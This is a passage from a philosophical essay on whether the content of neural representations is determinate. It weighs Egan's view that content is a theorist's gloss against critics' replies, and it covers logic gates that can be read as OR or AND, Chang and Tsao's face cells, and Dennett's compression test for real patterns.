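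Egan rejects the third premise, that a unit has determinate content only if something in the system privileges one variable set. On her account, "explanatory focus resolves indeterminacy". The interpretation function assigns a single content to each state, so a theorist who adopts "fly" can say whether the frog's cell is accurate when it fires at a pellet. Public language also helps fix the content. Scientists write in a language whose ordinary words refer to flies, rather than to the "fly stages", or brief slices of a fly's existence, that Quine's argument raises as an alternative.

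Without a gloss, however, the state has no accuracy conditions. Content is therefore relative to a gloss, as simultaneity is relative to a frame of reference. It is determinate, or fairly determinate, only once we specify a gloss. Coelho Mollo adds that content is only as determinate as the theorist's purposes require. If her explanation doesn't depend on the difference between a live fly and a dead one on a thread, her gloss may leave open whether the cell is accurate when it fires at the dead one.

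Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Oscar on Earth has thoughts about water, and his physically identical twin has thoughts about "twater". Egan prefers a comparison with temperature, saying that the two contents can pick out the same internal state, much as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* objects that the two numbers refer to the same property, whereas "water" and "twater" refer to different substances.

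The objection seems right about contents. The thought that a glass contains water is false if the glass contains twater, but no temperature reading becomes false when we convert it correctly to another scale. Egan's comparison works better for vehicles. The internal state corresponds to the temperature, and the contents correspond to the numbers we use to pick out that temperature. But like Davidson's use of temperature, the comparison means giving up any fact about whether the frog misperceived the pellet.

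### Matthen on edges and spheres

Mohan Matthen thinks cognitive content explains something the theory proper leaves out. In *Representationalism Defended*, he describes a retinal cell that fires faster than usual when light falls on the centre of its small patch of the image and darkness surrounds it. The cell fires more slowly in the reverse case, and at its usual rate when the whole patch is evenly lit. He summarises its response to an edge that is bright on the right with a function that equals 1 when the edge is just left of the centre, −1 when it is just right of the centre, and 0 otherwise.

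Matthen agrees with Egan that computing this function is different from representing edges in the world. A trick of the light can produce the same signals as a real edge, and we can't tell from the function that one of them is an error. The same is true of a sphere and a flat surface lit to look like one. Call the visual system's output in both cases C. When people see something that produces C, they cup their hands to pick it up, and if it is on a slope they expect it to roll. Matthen argues that if children everywhere develop these responses without needing much experience of spheres, the visual system itself treats C as a sign of a sphere. The content "sphere" would then rest on an innate feature of the system rather than on a theorist's commentary. He calls the notion of a "theory proper" an artificial distinction.

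Matthen developed his criticisms in a published response to Egan, and she replied. She agreed that a theorist has to consider the environment when working out what a mechanism computes, but in *Explaining Representation* she denies that this makes the environment part of the description of the mechanism itself. She writes that to show that scientists individuate states by their content, a critic would have to examine particular models and ask what they imply about the same mechanism in other circumstances. Matthen had also complained that neural networks are too "jittery" to compute exact functions. Egan answered that hand calculators are noisy too, and that any physical device computes a function only under idealisation.

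This does not fully answer the example of the sphere. Egan could say that C causes people to cup their hands, and that we gain nothing by adding that they take the object to be a sphere. But how people respond to C is a fact about them, and it favours "sphere" over "pattern of light" whatever the theorist's aim. Their responses count against premise 2, though they may not single out one content. People would also cup their hands around a slightly flattened ball and expect it to roll, so their responses fit "roughly round object" as well as "sphere".

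### Heemskerk and the face cells

According to Egan, content would belong to the theory proper only if it were both *essential* and *naturalistic*. Content is essential if scientists use it to tell one state or structure from another, and naturalistic if a natural relation determines it rather than a theorist's purposes. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts both conditions and argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques meets them.

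Chang and Tsao took images of 200 faces from an online database and marked landmarks on each by hand. The positions of the landmarks gave a face's shape, while its appearance included the texture and colour of the skin. They then used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements along which items differ most, and kept 25 dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance. The first shape dimension, for example, combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They used software to generate new faces with random values on all 50 dimensions, and recorded how single cells in the monkeys' brains responded to them.

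From these responses they calculated an axis for each cell, a list of 50 numbers that gives how strongly its firing depends on each dimension. If *f* is the list of values that describes a face and *a* is the cell's axis, the cell's response depends on their *dot product*:

a · f = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀

Cells in the middle face patches (ML/MF) responded mostly to shape, while cells in a patch further forward (AM) responded mostly to appearance. On average, a cell responded to about six dimensions. By combining the responses of about 200 cells, the researchers could reconstruct with high accuracy the face a monkey had seen.

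Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product, so Chang and Tsao must distinguish them by their content. Egan might reply that a dot product with one axis is a different function from a dot product with another. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that the numbers in an axis are arbitrary until we say which features of faces they refer to, and that without specifying those features we have not explained how the monkey recognises faces.

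To show that a change of content would change the system, he imagines that all faces become flat and that each gives off its own sound, to which the ML/MF cells now respond. The monkeys then either can no longer recognise faces or recognise them by a different process. But this thought experiment changes the cells' inputs along with their content, so Egan can attribute the difference to the inputs.

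Egan could also say that shape already belongs to her theory. Heemskerk argues that the ecological component is too broad to include shape in the right way, because it covers everything that reliably accompanies the cells' activity, including things that don't help the monkey recognise faces. However, Egan's reply to Mace and Roskies supplies something narrower, the causal relation between a vehicle and an experimental variable. The face study shows that scientists have to mention shape, but it is less clear that they have to say the cells represent it.

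The second half of Heemskerk's case threatens Egan more, because it concerns what could determine content without a theorist's aims. He proposes that a system represents a property only if it can detect that property and later stages of the brain can recover information about it. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but every later neuron responds to rates above 50 as it does to 50. An experimenter could use the recording to tell the colours apart, but the animal's brain could not, so the difference between them would not be part of the content.

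Heemskerk does not claim that these limits leave only one content, and he thinks a little indeterminacy is harmless if the content is precise enough to test. He also treats the label "face" as a gloss, because Chang and Tsao define "shape" technically but not "face". Chang and Tsao did the decoding themselves when they reconstructed the faces, and they inferred that the brain probably decodes its own signals in a similar way. Heemskerk says this inference needs further testing.

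Chang and Tsao's 50 dimensions also depend on choices they made. If another investigator replaced shape and appearance with their sum and difference, a cell that responds only to shape would be described as responding to both the sum and the difference. The algebra is the same as in the relabelling of the neurons that respond to loudness at the two ears.

Most cells in the ML/MF patches still respond along one set of directions in the space of faces, and most cells in the AM patch along another, though neither set lines up with the new dimensions. This difference in the monkey's brain gives an investigator a reason, independent of her own purposes, to separate shape from appearance.

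### Between realism and eliminativism

Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that views like Egan's are unstable because they either misdescribe what scientists do or turn into one of the positions they were meant to replace, realism or *eliminativism* (the view that science should stop talking about representations altogether). Neander raised similar doubts in a 2015 paper, and Coelho Mollo replied to both.

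Neander pointed out that a realist can agree that scientists attribute different contents for different purposes, since one attribution may be right and the others only convenient. Coelho Mollo accepts this and says that a pragmatist has to make the stronger claim that there is "nothing over and above content ascription". This concession matters for the argument about labels because it means that variation in how scientists describe a neuron cannot by itself show that the neuron's content is indeterminate.

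He also gives up Egan's argument from mechanisms that could work equally well in sight or hearing. Ramsey had objected that such a mechanism may still have a definite content in the animal it actually belongs to. Orlandi makes the same point with a barometer, which measures altitude in an aircraft even though it could also be used to check tyres. Coelho Mollo thinks pragmatists instead need evidence that scientists give the same states different contents for heuristic reasons, even in one kind of animal in one environment.

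Prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity help a monkey judge motion on some trials and colour on others. A realist can explain this difference by the cue and the monkey's training. Their mixed selectivity would support pragmatism only if the content changed with the researchers' purposes while the monkey's task stayed the same.

Eliminativism is a threat because, if the theory proper explains everything, scientists might one day drop the gloss. Coelho Mollo answers that they can't, because the capacities they want to explain, such as finding food or recognising a face, involve the world outside the animal. They will always need some way to show how a series of computations amounts to exercising such a capacity. Critics then ask why something that science can never do without should not count as real. He replies that philosophers have made good progress in explaining computation in physical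 terms but little in explaining content that way.

Neander also objected to the appeal to a theorist's aims because those aims are themselves mental states with content. Unless something else explains their content, the account presupposes what it was supposed to explain. Coelho Mollo replies that Egan's view concerns states inside the brain's mechanisms, and that a different theory can deal with the beliefs and intentions of whole people. This reply is harder to defend now that Egan's book extends the idea of a gloss to beliefs. If a scientist's aim has content only relative to a gloss, someone has to supply that gloss for reasons of their own. Egan could say that the scientist's aims causally affect her choices whatever content we give them, but then it would be less clear how an aim makes "fly" the right gloss and "food" the wrong one.

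Coelho Mollo's main reason for denying that there is a fact about content is what Neander called the "argument from despair". After about forty years of work, no realist theory has given a satisfactory account of determinate content or of error, whereas a pragmatist can explain both in terms of a theorist's aims. He acknowledges that pragmatism would lose most of its motivation if a realist theory succeeded.

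This is a weak argument for indeterminacy. Orlandi notes that if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. The failure of existing theories is a reason to doubt that anything in the system determines a single content, but we would also expect them to fail if the right theory were merely hard to find.

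## Whether vehicles and computations depend on the observer too

Egan can treat content as a gloss because she thinks the things it glosses are real. On her view, a theorist's aims help determine what a brain state represents, but not which states the brain has or which function it computes. If the states and the function also depended on the theorist, the theory proper would involve the same kind of choice as the gloss. The argument for indeterminacy would then apply to what a unit is and does, as well as to what it represents.

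In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the physical facts about a system can leave open both how its physical states are grouped into vehicles and how those vehicles are matched with numbers or truth values. An observer's choice might therefore enter at either step.

### One gate, two functions

Matching states with truth values is the simpler step to test. For example, suppose an electronic gate, S, has two inputs and one output, each at a high or low voltage. Its output is high when at least one input is high. An engineer can read high as 1 (true) and low as 0 (false), or the reverse.

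| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Low | High | High | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 0 |
| High | Low | High | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 0 |
| High | High | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

Suppose a gate's output is high when at least one input is high, and low only when both inputs are low. The gate computes OR if high means 1, and AND if low means 1. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, call a computation indeterminate when a system could be computing any of several functions and there is no fact about which.

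Engineers can agree on a convention, but Shagrir thinks the issue goes beyond convention. He imagines connecting S to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. In one setting, pressure sends a high voltage to the gate, and a high output moves the arm. The arm moves if either side is pressed, so we would naturally say that the gate computes OR. In another setting, pressure sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. The output is low only when both inputs are low, so the arm moves only if both sides are pressed, and we would naturally say that the gate computes AND. The gate is the same in both settings, so Shagrir infers that something outside it determines which function it computes.

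However, the less natural reading also works. If low means 1 in the first arm, then 1 stands for "no pressure" at the inputs and "no movement" at the output. The gate then computes AND, and the arm stays still exactly when there is no pressure on the left and none on the right, which is the same behaviour as moving when there is pressure on either side.

Engineers who use different readings will agree about faults too. Suppose S breaks and gives a low output when only its first input is high. An engineer who calls it an OR gate will say it wrongly turned 1 and 0 into 0, and one who calls it an AND gate will say it wrongly turned 0 and 1 into 1. The two never disagree about when the gate has failed, so "OR" and "AND" are more like Celsius and Fahrenheit than like the competing contents of the frog's cell.

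This does not make the difference between OR gates and AND gates unreal. In an earlier article also called *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Nir Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe a gate, G, whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) only when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. Replacing S with G would usually change what a circuit does. S is an OR gate and G is an AND gate if high is read as 1, and the names swap if low is read as 1, but the two gates compute different functions on either reading.

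Fresco and colleagues show that exchanging 1s and 0s often changes which function a structure computes, but not always. The exchange turns "exactly one input is 1" into "the inputs match", so it would change the description of cell R, which fires when exactly one of two things is present. But it leaves negation unchanged, along with any circuit built only from functions that it leaves unchanged. When the exchange does change the function, they think a scientist needs further evidence, such as from examining neighbouring structures, before concluding that a neural structure computes one particular function. They also speculate that the brain exploits this ambiguity by using a single structure for several tasks.

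### What might settle the function

Shagrir's own answer is that the function depends on what the voltages represent. S computes OR if high voltages represent pressure, and AND if low voltages do. Shagrir (2020), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, supports this view mainly with systems that carry out several computations at once, sometimes in the same physical properties. If he is right, distal content helps determine which function a system computes. This is a problem for Egan because she puts distal content in the gloss, so the computation would be partly a gloss as well.

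Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant facts outside the gate are causal. They concern which voltages reach the gate when something presses on the sensors, and we can explain when the arm moves without mentioning what those voltages represent. She adds that once we have specified how S behaves under different voltages, its computational description is fully determinate.

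Egan seems right that the wiring explains the arm's movements without any appeal to content. Her second claim is less convincing. The first three columns of the table completely specify how S responds, and they are the same in both settings and contain neither "OR" nor "AND". The wiring makes one name more natural, but investigators don't have to use that name, because they can rename the states of the sensors and the arm as well.

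Shagrir notes that because such renaming can extend to the whole system, some philosophers who reject his view appeal to the system's environment. This would make the function depend on the gate's surroundings, but not on an observer.

Others, including Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst, deny that matching states with truth values is part of the computation. Shagrir thinks this would undermine Egan's account, because mathematical content would then be as much a gloss as distal content. Dewhurst also identifies a computation partly by the specific voltages involved. Fresco and colleagues object that an AND gate that works between 0 and 10 volts would then compute a different function from one that works between 50 and 100 volts, which they find implausible.

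One could avoid this objection by identifying a computation with a pattern of responses, regardless of the voltages or what we call them. S has the same pattern under both readings, and so would a copy of S that ran on water pressure. This would also suit Egan, who wants the same computational description to apply to mechanisms in vision and hearing.

### Numbers or presidents

Marco Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, uses a similar swap against Egan's adding machine. If we can match a device's inputs with the numbers 1 to 9 and its outputs with 2 to 18, so that it adds, we can equally match its states with American presidents in order of office. The process we read as 7 + 9 = 16 then becomes a function that takes Jackson and Harrison, the 7th and 9th presidents, to Lincoln, the 16th. Facchin sees no principled way to choose between the two readings.

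He argues that looking at a larger system doesn't help either. If a gate computes AND and its output goes through a NOT gate, the pair computes "not both". If we exchange true and false throughout, the same pair computes "neither". A NOT gate on its own computes negation either way, but that still doesn't determine which of its states represents "true".

Facchin's charge is awkward for Egan because she rejects other theories of distal content partly for failing to deliver determinate contents. If mathematical contents are indeterminate too, her own account has the same problem. She would have to change that account to dismiss the charge by calling mathematical content part of the gloss, because she puts it in the theory proper.

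According to Shagrir, Egan replies in her book that deviant interpretations explain nothing, and that mathematical content serves to characterise the causal organisation behind a capacity. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan adds that calling the states representations of numbers is a trivial consequence of describing the system as computing a function. In her precis, she says that even mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale.

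This answers Facchin, but it requires Egan to concede that mathematical content is a convenient notation, and closer to the gloss than her division suggests. Over the range of the device, the presidents in order have the same structure as the numbers, so either list can be used to describe the same causal organisation, though the numbers are much easier to use. The theory's claims about the device itself are limited to what the two descriptions share, which does not include numbers. The concession barely weakens Egan's position, because she can still be a realist about the states and their effects on one another.

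Facchin also argues that mathematical content alone doesn't give a full explanation. Egan has explained why a hand overshoots a cup by saying that the motor system miscalculated a vector. But as Facchin points out, a mistake about the square root of 75 would not make anyone miss a cup unless the 75 was, say, an estimate of depth. Egan could reply that her ecological component already includes the correlation between that value and depth.

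His main example comes from artificial networks that classify images. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, but a network that classified the original correctly will confidently misclassify the altered version. These *adversarial examples* surprised researchers, although they knew which functions the networks computed. Facchin takes this as evidence that the mathematical description was not enough. But someone can know every number in a network without understanding why it treats two images differently, so the researchers' surprise does not show that they were missing a fact about content.

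Michael Kirchhoff attacks the computational description itself. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that the formula for Marr's edge filter assumes that light intensity varies smoothly and without noise, and the blurring extends over an infinite area. No neuron meets these conditions. He concludes that we should reject realism about computational vehicles as well as about distal content.

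Egan had already replied, much as she did to Matthen, that such a description can be approximately true and that otherwise laptops would not compute either. Her defence is persuasive against Kirchhoff's conclusion, since a map that draws a coastline too smoothly does not make the coast depend on the mapmaker. But several slightly different functions may fit the same noisy cells about equally well, so her defence does not fully settle which function the cells compute.

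### Grouping physical states

The choice of how to group physical states is harder to dismiss as a matter of notation. Suppose another gate, T, has three voltages: low, medium and high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. An engineer who counts high as 1 and low as 0 will find that T computes OR if she also counts medium as 1, and AND if she counts medium as 0.

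These engineers can disagree about faults. If T gives a high output when one input is high and the other low, the first engineer sees nothing wrong, because medium and high are the same state to her. The second says the output should have been 0 but was 1. Similarly, the frog's cell misrepresents the pellet on one reading but not on another.

The rest of the circuit may settle the matter. If the next component switches on at a medium voltage, it responds to medium and high in the same way, so the fault doesn't affect it. If it switches on only at a high voltage, the fault switches it on. The engineers can find out which kind it is by testing it. If T feeds one component of each kind, both groupings are real, each relative to a component, and neither depends on an engineer.

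### Recognising the same pattern twice

Finding out which differences matter to later stages is much harder in a brain, which is one source of Mace's doubts about realism. Scientists usually become confident that something is real by detecting it at different times and with different methods. To do this with a vehicle, they have to recognise the same pattern of activity the next day, in another animal or with another instrument. But no two patterns are exactly alike, so they have to decide which similarities count.

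For example, researchers can genetically modify animals so that active neurons produce a protein that glows green. They may then take the glowing cells to be the vehicle of a memory. The relevant property could be the cells' arrangement, their connections, or where they send signals. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because connections differ between brains and change within a single brain.

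The timing of a single neuron's spikes raises the same difficulty. Suppose a neuron fires 12, 18, 55 and 58 milliseconds after a picture appears on one trial, and 14, 35, 52 and 77 milliseconds after it appears on the next. Both trials have four spikes in the first 100 milliseconds, with two in each half. But the counts in successive 25-millisecond intervals are 2, 0, 2, 0 on the first trial and 1, 1, 1, 1 on the second. Whether the neuron did the same thing twice therefore depends on the length of the interval used to count spikes.

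Researchers deal with such variation by *coarse-graining*, which means ignoring some of the detail. They smooth the record of spikes, average over electrodes, or count how many neurons in a region were active. Mace thinks this is good scientific practice but denies that it supports realism about vehicles. A coarse description may merge patterns that the brain uses differently, or leave out details that the brain needs.

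She considers ways around the problem and finds that they don't avoid it. Researchers could build an instrument that detects only real vehicles, but to check it they would already need to know which patterns are real vehicles. They could stimulate cells and see whether behaviour changes, but stimulation is imprecise and alters several things at once, so they still couldn't tell which alteration produced the effect.

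Mace compares the first difficulty with a problem Hasok Chang has described in the history of measurement, where testing a measuring method seems to require knowing the quantity it measures. Early thermometer makers could not check that a liquid expanded evenly with temperature without a thermometer they already trusted. They still improved their instruments by correcting one against another, and temperature did not turn out to depend on the people measuring it. Neuroscientists might succeed in the same way, though Mace is right that they have not done so yet.

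Mace's arguments mostly concern what researchers can know, as she says in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*. She describes two problems. Researchers don't know where a vehicle's boundaries lie, such as which neurons belong to a group, and they don't know which of several candidates, including molecules, connections between neurons, and groups of cells, is the vehicle of a memory. She calls both problems "epistemic indeterminacies", and they are cases of underdetermination rather than indeterminacy. For instance, there could be a fact about which intervals in the spike record matter if the cells that receive the spikes add up their input over about 50 milliseconds.

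Mace still recommends pragmatism about vehicles, because the methods that normally settle such questions fail here. That may be good advice for people who have to run experiments now. But the failure of these methods doesn't show that vehicles depend on observers, since the facts about vehicles may merely be hard to discover. Coelho Mollo's argument from the failure of realist theories of content has the same weakness.

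### Finding vehicles by their contents

Mace and Roskies connect vehicles to content more directly by objecting that content can't be a mere gloss if neuroscientists need it to identify vehicles. They point out that experimenters keep revising the vehicle, the content and the supposed computation together. For example, an experimenter may start by treating a neuron's firing rate as the vehicle and later settle on the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole circuit.

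Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a label used to make a discovery need not be part of the resulting theory. A scientist may guess that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, discover exactly what makes them fire, and then correct her description of their content. Egan adds that theorists want theories that also hold in environments where the original label would not apply.

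A mechanic looking for the wire to a car's fuel gauge might drain the tank and see which wire's current falls. She starts from an idea of what the current stands for, but the current would have fallen in the same way without that idea, and to that extent the example supports Egan.

Mace and Roskies' argument is stronger if it concerns how researchers tell one vehicle from another. Suppose the mechanic measures 98 milliamps and then 99, and counts them as the same state because both occur when the tank is half full. Neuroscientists similarly average a neuron's activity over all the trials with the same direction of motion. If nothing else justified these groupings, content would be part of what makes two patterns the same vehicle.

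Egan therefore needs the system itself to group the states, independently of the label. In the car, a warning light that comes on below 40 milliamps separates currents above that value from those below it, regardless of what anyone knows about fuel. The equivalent in the brain would be later stages responding alike to the patterns that researchers have grouped together. Averaging over trials does not show whether they do, so experimenters have to change the activity and record the effects.

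### Whether the mixed view is stable

Mace and Roskies suspect that combining realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content will collapse into a more uniform view. It might become realism about both, which Heemskerk favours, or pragmatism about both, which they associate with Rosa Cao and Mazviita Chirimuuta. An early paper by Shagrir moves partway toward pragmatism about both, claiming that being a computer is a matter of perspective rather than discovery. Egan replies that she has separate reasons for her realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content, so neither undermines the other.

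Causal facts inside a system could fix its vehicles without fixing its distal contents. Tests on the next component can show whether it responds to medium and high voltages in the same way. Tests on the frog's brain can show what the cell's firing causes, but those effects are the same whether we call the cell's content "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

A theorist's aims still affect which vehicles she describes. Egan admits that any physical system has far more causal organisation than a given capacity requires, so someone who studies how a monkey judges motion will pick out different patterns from someone who studies how its neurons use energy. But both sets of patterns exist, whichever one a theorist chooses to describe.

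A realist about content can argue the same way. The frog's cell has a causal connection to flies and another to small dark moving things, and both exist whichever one a theorist mentions. If a theorist's selection is compatible with realism about vehicles, the realist can ask why it isn't compatible with realism about contents. Egan would answer that a causal connection has no accuracy conditions by itself, and that the theorist adds them in the gloss.

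Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, doubts that science could support the contrast Egan draws. She agrees that scientific explanations should mention only causes. But if scientists adopt that restriction before they start, their failure to find content among the causes does not show that content is less real. She thinks our ordinary notions of representing and being right or wrong belong to the practice of giving reasons, which science has no authority to revise. Her objection does not challenge realism about vehicles, but it removes one motive for treating content as less real.

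Errors in computation are a harder problem for the mixed view. Egan allows that a system can miscalculate, as in the example of the hand and the cup. Consider an adding device that goes from the states for 2 and 3 to the state for 5 in 99 cases out of 100, and to the state for 6 in the other. We can say that it adds and occasionally fails, or that it carries out a slightly random process and never fails. Both descriptions fit everything it does, so the disjunction problem arises here too.

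If the theorist's aims decide between these descriptions, then whether the device made a mistake depends on the theorist, and part of the theory proper is relative to the theorist's interests. If the device's design or history decides between them, Egan has to explain why the frog's evolutionary history can't also make snapping at a pellet a mistake. Egan could instead leave mistakes out of the theory proper and report only which states cause which others, and how often. That would keep the two halves of her view separate, but the theory proper would no longer explain a missed cup as a miscalculation.

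## Dennett's real patterns as a test for labels

Daniel Dennett proposed comparing rival descriptions of a system, such as the two accounts of the unreliable adding device, by how much each one shortens the record of what the system does.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) is about beliefs, which he had compared to centres of gravity. Critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. One thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were real, because the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon but the resultant force acts through a single point. Dennett replied that a point can be well defined without being worth believing in. His example was his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no scientific use. He wanted a test that beliefs and centres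 of gravity would pass and arbitrary inventions would fail.

### Compressing a noisy picture

Dennett's main example is six pictures, or frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which produced five black squares separated by white gaps. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise, from 1 per cent in the clearest frame to 50 per cent in the worst, where nobody can see the squares.

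Suppose a woman has to send one of these frames to a friend. She can always send a *bit map*, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For the clearest frame, she could instead describe the bar code and list the few dots that don't fit it, which is much shorter. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever thinks of it. She can't just give the frame a short name such as "F", because her system has to work for every possible frame, and naming them all would take 900 bits per name.

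The saving depends on how many exceptions a pattern has. Take 1,000 cells, each black or white, and a pattern that is wrong about a fraction *p* of them. If the exceptions fall at random, an efficient code for them needs on average:

1,000 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

At 1 per cent noise, each of the 10 exceptions takes about 6.6 bits to encode and each of the other 990 cells about 0.015, for a total of 81 bits. At 25 per cent, each of the 250 exceptions takes 2 bits and each of the other 750 cells about 0.415, for a total of 811. At 50 per cent, every cell takes 1 bit, as it does in the bit map.

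| Noise | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 919 |
| 10% | 469 | 531 |
| 25% | 811 | 189 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 |

The sender also has to state the pattern itself, so a pattern with 25 per cent noise passes the test only if she can state it in fewer than 189 bits. Noise also makes ordinary image files harder to compress. Geometry Matters, a website that summarises work by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, gives the example of six checkerboard images of 65 kilobytes each. As the noise increases, their compressed sizes rise from 1 kilobyte to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65.

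People may fail to notice a pattern that passes the test. If someone rewrote a frame with 10 per cent noise as hexadecimal digits, one for every four dots, readers would probably think the digits were random, because the squares are ten dots wide and don't line up with the digits. Dennett says the pattern would still be there.

### The Game of Life

Dennett's other example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. For example, if three cells in a horizontal row are on and the cells around them are off, the two end cells each have one neighbour on, so they go off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on, and the cells directly above and below it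 have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

A *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears one step further along a diagonal every four ticks. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that in 400 ticks it will be 100 steps further on if nothing gets in its way. She doesn't have to apply the rule to every cell 400 times. Yet no cell moves, and after a few ticks the glider consists of entirely different cells.

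One could in principle build a computer out of gliders and similar objects and program it to play chess. The pattern would cover something like ten trillion cells. An observer who knew it was a chess computer could often predict what it would do next by working out the best chess move. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or debris might damage the machine, but she would avoid an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett thinks we make the same trade-off when we predict that a man will duck because he sees a brick coming and doesn't want it to hit him.

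### Two observers and mild realism

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but has only 5 per cent noise. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones points out that his bets are quicker to work out and that he is getting just as rich. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much money wrong bets lose and how much work the calculations take.

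Brown's pattern includes Jones's, so the two don't really conflict. Their patterns do conflict in a later example, where each interprets the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she will do, but Brown predicts a drastic decision that Jones does not expect. If Ella makes that decision, Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. Over the years their records may be equally good, and neither may find anything in his failures that would help him improve. Dennett says that no deeper fact would then show which of them had described Ella's real beliefs, and "the choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer".

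This is why Dennett rejects Davidson's comparison with temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature, but Jones and Brown make different predictions about what Ella will do. In a footnote, Dennett recalls an earlier example that is closer to the adding device. Two people agree about everything a machine will do but interpret it as carrying out different computations. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about when. Dennett says there is no answer to which computation it is really carrying out.

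Dennett calls his position mild realism. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) had already written that belief is objective, but that only someone who treats a system as a rational agent can detect it. This strategy predicts that the system will do what it ought to do, given what it ought to believe and want. Jerry Fodor's realism is stronger, because it requires the brain to contain structures that match the beliefs. Dennett thinks that a pattern can be real even if it didn't come from a perfect original. To illustrate, he made a second set of frames by starting with blurred bands of dots and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. The result looks much like bar code, although no step of the process contained a perfect bar code.

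In *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, Brons (2019) concludes from this that belief reports describe the contents of beliefs without specifying them exactly. "Hanako believes that John drives a Toyota" and "Hanako believes that John drives a green Toyota" may describe one belief in more or less detail, much as "bar code" and "bar code with 25 per cent noise" describe one frame. Some labels for neurons may also differ only in how much detail they give.

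### From beliefs to labels

Dennett's view was about the beliefs of people and other whole agents, so applying it to neuron labels extends it. There is some precedent for this. According to Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up*, Burnston has argued that neuroscientists' models of decision-making rest on real patterns in brain activity. But those patterns are in the vehicles of representation, and a label is often meant to give the content as well.

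We can apply the test by treating a label as a prediction about when a cell will fire. Suppose an investigator shows a monkey moving dots on 1,000 trials and records whether a cell fires on each. The label "dots moving right" predicts the cell's behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of trials. The label "red dots" is correct on 75 per cent, because most of the red dots in this experiment happened to move right. Specifying the exceptions takes 81 bits for the first label and 811 for the second. Both labels capture real patterns in the record, but the first is far better regardless of the investigator's interests.

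The test can also favour one variable over others in a population. Imagine 100 cells, 90 of which respond like cell R in the earlier table, firing when exactly one of A and B is present. Of the rest, 5 respond only to A and 5 only to B. Recording whether each cell fires in each of the four conditions takes 400 bits. Defining the three kinds of cell and recording which kind each cell belongs to takes only about 70. An investigator who started with A and B would save space by introducing a short term for "A and B differ", since she would need it 90 times. That term is the variable C, which a colleague who started with A and C would already have. Their descriptions would differ in length only by the length of the definition.

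So the data can give investigators a reason to adopt a variable, regardless of which list they started with. But the saving comes from sorting the cells by how they fire. It would be just as large if the investigators called cells like R "kind 3" and said nothing about what those cells represent.

The frog shows a more serious limitation of the test. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions the frog's cell fires at 450 flies and 50 pellets, and stays silent the other 500 times, when nothing is moving. "Small dark moving thing" predicts the record perfectly, while "fly" has 50 exceptions, which take about 286 bits to encode. "Small dark moving thing" is therefore the better label by this test, even though it implies that the frog never makes a mistake.

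The problem extends beyond frogs. Every firing that is an error under a given label is an exception, and each exception takes extra bits to encode. The test therefore favours labels under which regular errors count as correct firings, leaving only rare or irregular errors as noise. This gives a theory of content based only on compression its own version of the disjunction problem. Dennett's own account of belief is less vulnerable, because it starts from what an agent ought to believe, given its situation and purposes. But that standard comes from the idea of a rational agent rather than from counting bits, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a single cell.

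### What a tie would mean

Two sets of variables can also do equally well. In the simplest ties, one set might be the loudness at each ear, and the other the sum and difference of those two values. If the contents the two sets suggest are accurate under the same conditions, both sets describe the same pattern, and the tie gives no reason to call the content indeterminate.

A tie between labels with different exceptions is more like the case of Ella. Suppose that labels F and G each predict a cell's firing correctly on 900 of 1,000 trials and are never wrong on the same trial. Encoding the exceptions to either label takes 469 bits. The labels agree on 800 trials and disagree on the other 200, of which F is right on 100 and G on the other 100.

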